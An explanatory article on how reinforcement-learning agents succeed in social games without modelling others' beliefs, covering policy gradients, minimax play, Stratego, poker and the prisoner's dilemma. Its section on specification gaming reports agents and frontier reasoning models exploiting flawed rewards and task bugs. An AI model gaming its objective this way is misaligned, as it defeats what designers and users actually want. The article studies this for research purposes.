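# How reinforcement-learning agents win social games without modelling other agents' beliefs

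## What does it mean to win a social game without modelling beliefs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go, chess, poker and video games, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits some of them with strategies beyond human expertise. All of these games can be social games, meaning that the outcome depends on other agents who have their own information or goals.

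People play social games partly by working out what the other players think. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and belief modelling is one part of it. An agent models beliefs if it represents what another agent takes to be true and uses this to choose its actions, including when the other agent is wrong.

A trained agent may win a social game without modelling other agents' beliefs. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an artificial agent may learn a simpler decision rule or rely on an accidental correlation where a person would use theory of mind, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent has learned any theory of mind. Loose terminology makes this even harder. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a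 Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that machine theory of mind had no rigorous formal definition before his own.

### How an agent learns to play

Everything a trained agent does comes from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation, the policy assigns a probability to each available action, the agent takes one, and a reward $r_t$ follows. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

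$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. No term in this expression stands for what the other players think. Their thoughts affect the total only through what they do.

In most social games the agent sees only part of the situation, which is called partial observability. A poker player, for example, cannot see the other hands and has to act on probabilities, whereas both Go players see the whole board. Agents usually train through self-play, in which they play against or alongside copies of themselves, often including older ones. Self-play provides endless opponents at roughly the right level, but Zhang and colleagues list as one of its limitations that it can settle on a strategy that is not the best.

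### Beliefs about the game, beliefs about beliefs, and habits

Discussions of trained agents often confuse three kinds of knowledge that can help a poker player. "She probably holds an ace" is a belief about the hidden state of the game. "She thinks I hold nothing" is a belief about another agent's belief. "She folds two times in three when I raise" is a pattern learned from her behaviour, and it would be just as useful if she had no beliefs at all.

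An agent can form beliefs about a hidden state without modelling anyone else's beliefs. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with the tiger game, a single-player puzzle. One of two doors hides a prize with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The player can open a door or listen for a growl, which carries a penalty of 1, and hears the growl from the wrong side 15% of the time. Starting from even odds, one growl from the left makes it 85% likely that the tiger is on the left. With one move remaining, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if that probability is above 90%, because at 90% the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 97%.

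When a second player joins the same game, an agent can keep its "flat" beliefs by treating the other player's actions as chance events. In one of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's examples, the agent assumes that each door has a 10% chance of opening by itself on each turn. Their alternative is an agent with interactive beliefs, which assigns probabilities both to the state of the world and to models of the other agent, including that agent's preferences and beliefs. Such an agent does at least as well as the flat one and usually better, but it needs more computation because the other agent may have beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on without limit.

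The same framework also includes "subintentional" models, which predict what another agent will do without ascribing beliefs or rationality to it. One example is fictitious play, which assumes that the other player draws its actions from a fixed distribution and estimates that distribution from past moves. More elaborate subintentional models can track several internal states. A behaviour rule is also subintentional, because it links visible cues to actions without representing anyone's beliefs.

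A good enough habit can produce the same behaviour as insight into another agent. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that a system can predict another agent perfectly by relying on a variable that correlates perfectly with what that agent is considering. They think this matters little, because in their view theory of mind should refer to a capability rather than a mechanism, and reinforcement-learning methods that build no explicit model of other agents can express every behaviour that model-building methods can. They are right for any fixed set of situations. But in a situation that training never included, the correlation may fail, and a rule based on that variable can then lead to a different action than a model of the belief would.

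Riemer and colleagues draw a second distinction relevant to defining belief modelling, between "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, and "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own play to them. They had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would average 0, one point per round short of the best reply. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves, yet fell 0.857 points per round short. A small table-based learner, which had no conception of an opponent and only kept track of what had followed the previous round's moves, fell 0.083 short.

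Those language models are old, but *EnactToM* (2026) found the same gap in seven newer ones, which it tested on cooperative tasks for embodied agents. On the hard tasks, the models answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about beliefs correctly, but none completed any task reliably across repeated runs. Correct statements about what a partner believes are therefore weak evidence that an agent acts on them. Well-adapted play is also weak evidence that an agent models beliefs, as the table-based learner shows.

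### First-order and second-order belief, and the false-belief test

Developmental psychologists use a standard test of whether a child represents someone else's belief, and most tests for machines derive from it. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) presents it as a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, Ayla moves it to the toy box. The child is then asked where Murat will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the drawer, since he did not see Ayla move it. Most three-year-olds say the toy box, where the chocolate is.

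The toy-box answer is zero-order because it describes the actual state of the world. Giving the drawer answer requires a first-order belief, which is a belief about what Murat believes. If Murat saw the move through the window and Ayla did not notice him, answering "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" requires a second-order belief, which is a belief about what one person believes another believes. The answer is again the drawer.

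This version of the story has a flaw that recurs throughout the study of trained agents. A child who says "toy box" might be reporting either where the chocolate is or where Murat thinks it is. In a modified story, the mother moves the chocolate once more, to the TV stand, while both children are out. Zero-order reasoning then leads to the TV stand, first-order to the toy box, and second-order to the drawer. Arslan and colleagues put stories of this kind to 72 children aged five and six. Only 17% of the answers were correct, while 65% of the wrong answers were first-order and 29% were zero-order. Most of the children who failed were therefore reasoning about a belief, but the wrong one, which the standard story could not have revealed.

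A false-belief trial is a round in which another agent believes something untrue, so its belief and the truth predict different actions. When everyone's beliefs are correct, an agent that tracks only the world makes the same predictions as one that tracks other agents' beliefs.

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) built something close to such a test in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained an agent on a simplified simulation of an earlier chimpanzee experiment, in which a subordinate animal got more food when its dominant rival could not see one of the pieces. The agent gained 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food within it. After 20 million training steps, the best version took the food in 93.4% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it should not. But the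 right choice always depends only on the dominant's position, the direction it faces and the food's position, so a geometric rule is enough. The dominant was also never mistaken about where the food was. Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, meaning the right behaviour after extensive training on one task, because children and chimpanzees pass comparable tests without training on them.

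### The two-box game

A smaller game, constructed here as an illustration, adds the missing false beliefs. Its scores come from arithmetic and not from an experiment.

A learner and a rival both see food worth 2 in one box and food worth 1 in another. They then each choose a box at the same time. The rival always chooses the box it believes holds the 2. The learner gets the food in the box it chose, or nothing if the rival chose the same box. In a share $q$ of the rounds, before either player chooses, a screen blocks the rival's view while the contents of the boxes are swapped. Only the learner sees the swap, so these rounds are false-belief trials in which the rival goes to the box that now holds the 1.

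A policy's average score is $(1-q)$ times its score in an ordinary round plus $q$ times its score in a swapped round. Four policies compare as follows when a tenth of the rounds are swapped ($q = 0.1$).

| Learner's policy | Ordinary round | Swapped round | Average at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the small food | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always take the large food | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Work out what the rival believes, and take the other box | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
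| Take the large food if the screen was down during a swap, otherwise the small | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

An agent that always takes the small food earns more than four fifths of the best possible score without attending to the rival, the screen or the swap. How far it falls short of the best score depends on $q$.

The habit is also a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, although a quite different policy would score higher. Suppose the learner takes the large food with probability $p$ in every round, regardless of what has happened. Its average becomes $0.9(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.9 - 0.7p$, so any increase in $p$ lowers the score, and taking the large food in one round in ten brings it down to 0.83. A learner that already treated swapped rounds differently could improve by small steps, because taking the large food with probability $p$ in those rounds alone yields $0.9 + 0.2p$. Only a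 learner that does not yet make this distinction gets stuck, but every untrained learner starts out that way.

The screen rule, by contrast, scores 1.1, the same as working out the rival's belief. No policy can score higher, because the rival leaves food worth 1 in every ordinary round and food worth 2 in every swapped one. In this game, the rival is mistaken exactly when a swap happens behind the screen, so the screen is the kind of correlated variable that Riemer and colleagues describe. More rounds under the same rules would not show which of the two policies a high-scoring learner had acquired. That would take a round that separates the cue from the belief, such as one in which the rival peeks around the screen.

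*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model's success at a task is evidence about whether it has theory of mind only if the task requires theory of mind. The paper also warns that even then, spurious correlations are a concern. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found theory-of-mind tasks on which shortcuts alone reach up to 99% accuracy.

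### Local optima, exploits and specification gaming

A shortcut is any strategy that earns the reward without the reasoning the designer meant to elicit. If the designer of the two-box game wanted belief modelling, both the small-food habit and the screen rule are shortcuts, but they need opposite remedies.

With the small-food habit, the game already rewards a better policy, but the learner has failed to find it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a learner may know one good policy without having tried many better ones, and that it can discover them only by exploring, which means giving up some immediate reward. More exploration, longer training or a better learning algorithm can all help without any change to the game.

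The screen rule is an exploit, a strategy that scores well because of a gap in the rules, the reward or the other players. This noun has little to do with the verb "exploit" in reinforcement-learning textbooks, which means sticking with the best policy found so far. Here the gap is that, under the rules, the screen and the rival's ignorance always occur together. Better learning cannot help because no policy scores higher than the screen rule in the game as written, so the designer has to change the game.

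Researchers call exploits of this sort specification gaming or reward hacking, meaning behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues stress that whether this is a fault depends on the aim, since an unexpected route to high reward is a good result for someone testing a learning algorithm but not for someone who wants a stack of blocks.

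Watching an agent play may not reveal whether it is under-trained or reward hacking. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows this with a small task in which the agent can end an episode by entering a pit. Exact calculation shows that seeking out the pit becomes the best policy once its reward exceeds 7.774. With the reward set at 5, agents still headed for the pit because they had not learned well enough to find the better alternative. With the reward at 20, they headed for the pit in all ten training runs, and this was the best policy for the reward as written. More training would have been sensible in the first case but useless in the second. *Q-Learning Lab* at first mistook the under-trained agents for reward hackers.

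Stronger learning algorithms are more likely to escape a local optimum, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may also find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. Recent evidence from language models is consistent with this warning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested exploited flaws in its tasks, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often this happened.

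The right fix depends on where the gap lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which need a new reward, from loosely constrained environments, which need new rules or fixed bugs. The Lego task had a flawed reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground; it had found a bug in its environment. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary between the two categories fuzzy because reward and environment jointly define a task. The two-box game is near that boundary. Its designer could reward the learner separately for reporting the rival's belief, or keep the payoffs and add rounds in which the rival finds out about the swap.

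## When does a game reward belief modelling at all?

A game rewards belief modelling only if acting on what another player believes earns more than the best policy that ignores it. How much more depends on the rules, the payoffs and the other players. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can secure a good result against any opponent without modelling them.

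### Safe play against any opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then rock earns $s-p$ on average, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. These add up to zero, so a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 averages zero whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance.

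John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. If $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is the first player's expected payoff when it plays strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\tau$, then

$$v=\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)=\min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\tau).$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. A strategy that reaches the maximum on the left is a minimax strategy, and it earns at least $v$ against every $\tau$. No strategy can guarantee more, because the right-hand side means that a good enough opponent can limit the player to at most $v$. If both players use minimax strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

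*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) defines the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ as $v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$, the gap between the game's value $v$ and the strategy's worst-case payoff. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

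### Stratego without a model of the opponent

This kind of play extends to the board game Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces stand but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called DeepNash to approximate a Nash equilibrium of the game through self-play.

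Ordinary self-play tends to cycle in such games. A learner that favours rock leads its copy to play paper, which leads the first to play scissors, and so on. DeepNash's training method damps the cycle by subtracting a penalty, $\eta\log\left(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\right)$, from the reward when the policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a$ more often than a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this altered reward converges to a stable policy, which becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues can prove that this sequence leads to an equilibrium in small games. In Stratego it leads only to an approximation, and nobody can measure how good the approximation is, because computing the best reply to a policy is intractable in a game of this size.

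DeepNash has no explicit model of the opponent and does not estimate which pieces the opponent is hiding. It still won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games platform, and it sometimes bluffed. In one game it chased an enemy 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece, as a player might with a 10, the strongest piece. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues use words like "deception" for such moves because a human observer naturally would. An agent can learn these moves from reward alone. If a policy chased only with strong pieces, every chase would reveal that the piece was strong, so a policy that is hard to exploit must sometimes chase with weak ones.

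DeepNash's record later looked less impressive. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents there did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

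The Stratego agent Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the agent would not adapt to him. Ataraxos has a "belief network", but it predicts the ranks of hidden pieces, not what the opponent believes. Its predictions are not tailored to the opponent either, because the network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself. Before each move, the agent samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from this network and simulates play from them. This search raised its Elo, a rating of playing strength, from 2,095 to 2,218. When the search instead used guesses suited to an opponent that moves at random, the rating was 2,148, although the margins of error of the two search results overlap. Good predictions of hidden pieces therefore probably help,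 but Ataraxos achieved a superhuman result without modelling what Niemeijer thought.

Stratego has a parallel in Generals.io, another two-player strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by plain self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

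### What safe play gives up

A minimax strategy protects a player against the strongest possible opponent but may gain little against a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move equally often averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper gains 1 every round. In more complex games, an equilibrium strategy does benefit from outright blunders, so it can win most of its games while staying fixed, but it does not adapt to an opponent's particular weakness.

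In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) measured the loss in Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly. Against a "maniac" that raised far too often, the equilibrium strategy earned 0.018 big blinds per hand (a big blind is poker's standard unit of betting), while an agent trained to detect and exploit such tendencies earned 0.839. Part of the gap comes from how Caen and colleagues created the opponents. They distorted the equilibrium strategy only at decisions where it already chooses randomly among several actions, and such distortions lose nothing against an equilibrium player.

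Exploiting others also carries a risk. The same agent did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy against an opponent that called slightly too often, and 0.050 worse against the equilibrium itself. Across all twelve flawed opponents, it gained 0.106 on average.

The maniac and the other opponents were tables of probabilities with no beliefs about the agent, and the agent tracked how often they folded, called and raised. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose and gave their agent the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc Hold'em it earned 1.10 big blinds per hand from a set of weak opponents, also fixed tables, but only 0.54 when the researchers hid the record. The extra gain from a weak opponent thus rewards learning its habits, and rewards belief modelling only if the opponent's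 actions depend on beliefs that its past habits do not reveal.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to other games

In a cooperative game, playing one's part of an equilibrium guarantees very little. Suppose two partners each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. If one player is trained for the first and the other for the second, they earn nothing, even though each plays an equilibrium strategy perfectly. Choosing at random guarantees an average of only half what coordinated partners earn.

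The guarantee fails with three players, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, everyone averages zero and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them agree to always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, pays 2 in half the rounds and loses 1 per round on average. A Nash equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it doesn't protect a player when several others change together.

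Minimax play also has a drawback in mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests conflict only in part. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) observes that minimax play assumes an unknown opponent will do the most harm it can, and so misses the benefits that the players could create for each other. In the two-box game, for example, a learner that takes the large food a third of the time and the small food otherwise averages 2/3 wherever the rival goes, and no other strategy guarantees more. But the rival wants food and has no interest in hurting the learner, and when there are no swaps, always taking the small food earns 1.

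### Simple rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Even without a minimax guarantee, a mixed-motive game may not reward modelling the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives the most common payoffs as 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but when the game is repeated, players can reward and punish each other.

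Tit for tat is a behaviour rule with a single cue, the other player's previous move. It cooperates in the first round and then copies that move in each later round. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts that it won the computer tournament the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran among strategies submitted by theorists. It never outscores the player it faces, because it defects only after the other player has. Its high totals come from the long runs of mutual cooperation it makes possible.

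In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found rules almost as simple that do outscore their opponents. These "zero-determinant" strategies depend only on the previous round, yet can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. The following example makes player X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 three times as large as player Y's.

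| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each chance in the last column is X's own last move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. The fourth column therefore determines how much X's chance of cooperating rises or falls from one round to the next. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling. The fourth column must then average zero too, so X's surplus is three times Y's whatever Y does.

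Both players average 1 per round if Y always defects, but Y averages 1.91 and X 3.73 if Y always cooperates. A player that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore drift towards full cooperation and give X the larger share. Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with a theory of mind about the opponent can do better, and that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can refuse it at a cost to both. Y could defect on purpose until X offered better terms.

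Such a refusal works only if X can change its strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against programs that used either extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the match was long and the players knew they faced a computer. People have a theory of mind, but it does little to help them influence a program whose strategy is fixed.

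### Games that change from round to round

Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, argue that tit for tat succeeds because the standard repeated games are too simple. In a fixed game, "cooperate" means the same thing every round, so a rule about moves is enough. They compared three kinds of agent in simulated tournaments where the payoffs changed each round.

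The first kind of agent played tit for tat. The second assumed the other player would choose at random and used the current payoffs to maximise $v_{\text{self}}+\lambda v_{\text{other}}$, its own payoff plus a weight $\lambda$ times the other player's. The third had the same goals but inferred the other player's $\lambda$ from that player's past choices and used it to predict the next one. Qi and Vul gave the second and third kinds weights of 0 (selfish), 1 (altruistic) and −1 (spiteful), which made seven agents including tit for tat. Every pair played 100 rounds, and the tournament ran 20 times. Qi and Vul then simulated evolution, with successful agents becoming more common.

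| Games in the tournament | Average payoffs of tit for tat and the two selfish agents | Result of simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | All three similar | Tit for tat dominates |
| Symmetric two-choice games | Both selfish agents beat tit for tat | About 70% selfish agents without theory of mind, 30% with it |
| All two-choice games | Tit for tat no better than random; the agent with theory of mind generally best | The selfish agent with theory of mind dominates |

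Theory of mind gave an advantage only when the two players' payoffs could differ in arbitrary ways. Variety alone was not enough. In the symmetric games, the agent that assumed random opponents still did better, partly because agents with theory of mind mistook each other for agents without it.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The successful agent inferred how much the other player cared about its payoff, which is a preference rather than a belief. All players saw the payoffs, so none could hold a false belief about the game, and the tournaments did not test belief modelling. They also did not include a trained agent that could learn its own shortcuts from the payoffs and the other player's moves. Qi and Vul make a good case that rules about fixed moves fail when games vary, but such games may require only a model of the other player's goals.

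### How many levels of belief are worth modelling?

Where modelling others does help, a player must still decide how many orders of belief to model. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Ann has been playing rock. A zero-order Bob looks only at her past moves, expects more rock and plays paper. A first-order Ann realises that Bob expects rock and will play paper, so she plays scissors. A second-order Bob foresees this and plays rock, and a third-order Ann answers with paper. Because the game has only three moves, the third-order player chooses the same move as the zero-order player.

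*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated agents in four competitive games to measure the benefit of each order of theory of mind. First-order and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents of a lower order. A third order added comparatively little advantage.

Success in such contests depends on a player's depth of modelling relative to its opponent's, and a player with a shallow model can be easy to mislead. Alon and colleagues demonstrated this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offered a receiver part of one unit of money, and if the receiver refused, both got nothing. The receiver assumed that the sender was either a bargainer, who would raise its offers after a refusal, or a machine making random offers. Refusing a random sender would not improve its later offers, so the receiver's best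 policy towards one was to accept everything.

A deeper sender, which simulated the receiver's beliefs, took advantage of this. It opened with a generous offer that a bargainer would hardly ever make, so the receiver concluded that the offers were random. The sender then cut its offers sharply, and the receiver kept accepting. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. This is belief modelling in the full sense, because the sender planted a false belief and based its later offers on that belief. However, the simulation favours the sender by giving it an accurate model of how the receiver thinks.

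The receiver's best protection was a statistical check rather than a deeper model. Alon and colleagues had the receiver test whether the offers and its own earnings looked typical of any sender it knew, and refuse all further offers if they did not. The threat of refusal forced the sender to vary its offers and narrowed the gap in earnings, but a check that was too sensitive also triggered against senders that really were random.

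### The value of belief modelling in the two-box game

The two-box game makes it possible to calculate exactly what a model of the rival's belief is worth for any share $q$ of swapped rounds. Working out the rival's belief averages $(1-q)+2q=1+q$, always taking the small food $1-q$, and always taking the large food $2q$. The gain over the better of the two fixed choices is

$$(1+q)-\max(1-q,\,2q)=\min(2q,\,1-q).$$

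| Share of swapped rounds, q | Always small | Always large | Belief modelling | Gain over the best fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Belief modelling gains nothing against a rival that is always right or always wrong, because the rival is then predictable and a fixed choice does just as well. The gain is largest where $2q=1-q$, at $q=1/3$. Belief modelling then earns 4/3, twice as much as the best fixed choice. A rival that is wrong a third of the time is also the worst possible rival for a learner that ignores the screen, since it holds the learner to the 2/3 that minimax play guarantees.

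A designer who wants to penalise fixed habits should therefore make false beliefs common but not universal. The screen rule earns $1+q$, the same as belief modelling, so no choice of $q$ penalises it.

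## Why does reinforcement learning settle on the simpler strategy?

Agents may never learn belief modelling even when a game rewards it. In the two-box game with a tenth of the rounds swapped, a typical learner drifts towards always taking the small food and may keep doing so for a long time, even though belief modelling would bring more reward. This happens because of how the learner changes its policy after each batch of rounds.

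### What the policy gradient reinforces

Many game-playing agents learn by a policy-gradient method. Their policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and the method moves these numbers in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the reward from one game, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly what the agent usually earns. The difference $R-b$ is called the advantage. The last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action $a_t$ more likely after the observation $o_t$. The update therefore makes every action in a game more likely if the game went better than usual, and less likely if it went worse.

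The update formula does not include the reason for a reward. A bluff may succeed because the learner judged correctly what the opponent believed, or because that opponent folds to every raise, and the update is the same in both cases. Over many games, the effects of lucky accidents tend to cancel out, while a cue that regularly precedes reward gains influence over the policy, whether or not it has anything to do with beliefs.

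For a choice between two options, the update becomes very simple. Suppose the learner takes the first option with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the options earn $A$ and $B$ on average. Its expected reward is $pA+(1-p)B$, and a small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)(A-B).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the learner takes both options equally often, but only about 0.01 when it takes the first option once in a hundred times. A learner that has nearly abandoned an option therefore returns to it slowly, even if that option is much better.

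### Rare decisive rounds

In a swapped round of the two-box game, taking the large food earns a reward of 2 and taking the small food earns nothing. Swapped rounds make up a share $q$ of the total, so the update towards taking the large food in these rounds is $2q\cdot p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's current chance of taking it in a swapped round.

| Share of swapped rounds | Update at p = 0.5 | Update at p = 0.01 |
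|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| q = 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.007 |

The smallest of these updates is smaller than the largest by a factor of about 3 because swaps are rarer, and by a further factor of about 25 because the learner is less likely to take the large food when a swap happens. At $q=0.1$ and $p=0.01$, the learner takes the large food in a swapped round only once in a thousand rounds. With a fixed step size, raising $p$ from 1% to 50% takes about eight times as long as raising it from 10% to 50%.

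The habit follows from the same formula. A learner that does not yet tell swapped rounds from ordinary ones has a single $p$ for both, and its update is $(3q-1)\,p(1-p)$. At $q=0.1$ and $p=0.5$ this is −0.175, so the learner moves towards choosing the small food in every round. By the time its network begins to distinguish the swapped rounds, $p$ may already be close to zero. At $q=1/3$, where belief modelling gains most over a fixed choice, the update is zero, so a learner can still be near $p=0.5$ when it begins to distinguish them.

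### Reward that arrives only at the end

In many social games, reward comes only when the game is over. The update then weights every action in a game by the same advantage, so a remark becomes more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, whether or not it helped. Averaging over many games corrects this, but slowly.

Suppose a well-chosen question raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, and the team asks it in half of all games. The expected difference in win rates between games with and without the question reaches twice its standard error, the usual measure of random variation, after about 10,000 games. For a move that raises the chance from 50% to 70%, this takes fewer than 100 games. Agents therefore learn moves with large, immediate effects long before moves that work through other players' beliefs, which may help explain why some crewmates trained on the hidden-role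 game Among Us stay silent.

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) reports a related difficulty in a game in which two agents compete for food in a maze and see only the cells around them. The basic agent learned to estimate the value of each move, and each update passed information about reward back by only one step. Some of its training runs failed in three of the four settings with such updates. An agent that also received a map of the opponent's probable destination never failed. On the maze with densely placed food, the agent with the map kept its advantage even when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map after training, so part of the benefit came from more stable learning. However, the agent did not learn to model its opponent from reward. The map came from a separate network trained on records of where opponents went.

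### Early loss of exploration

A policy that has settled on one option produces hardly any evidence about the others. In self-play, the advantage can also fall to 0. If two copies of an agent play alike and every match ends in a draw, the reward and the baseline are both 0, so the update is 0.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observed such stalls in *Breaking the Impasse*, where they trained language models through self-play on three conversational games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Negotiation, players trade resources that they value differently, and in Two Dollar they split a sum of money under hidden instructions. During ordinary self-play training on Negotiation, the reward and the length of games rose as expected, but the win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell. Almost all the training matches were ending the same way.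 Wang and colleagues show that the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward, so learning stops when outcomes no longer vary.

Their method, Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT), detects the stall and intervenes. It keeps two running averages of the reward: $b_{\text{fast}}$, which follows recent games closely, and $b_{\text{slow}}$, which changes gradually. If the two agree, the results have stopped changing. DEPT also measures how varied the outcomes are through their entropy $H$, which is 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 if only one of them occurs. The strength of the intervention is

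$$\lambda=\left(1-\tanh\left|b_{\text{fast}}-b_{\text{slow}}\right|\right)\sqrt{1-H}.$$

If 98% of matches are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, $H$ is about 0.10. If the averages are also equal, $\lambda$ is about 0.95, close to its maximum of 1.

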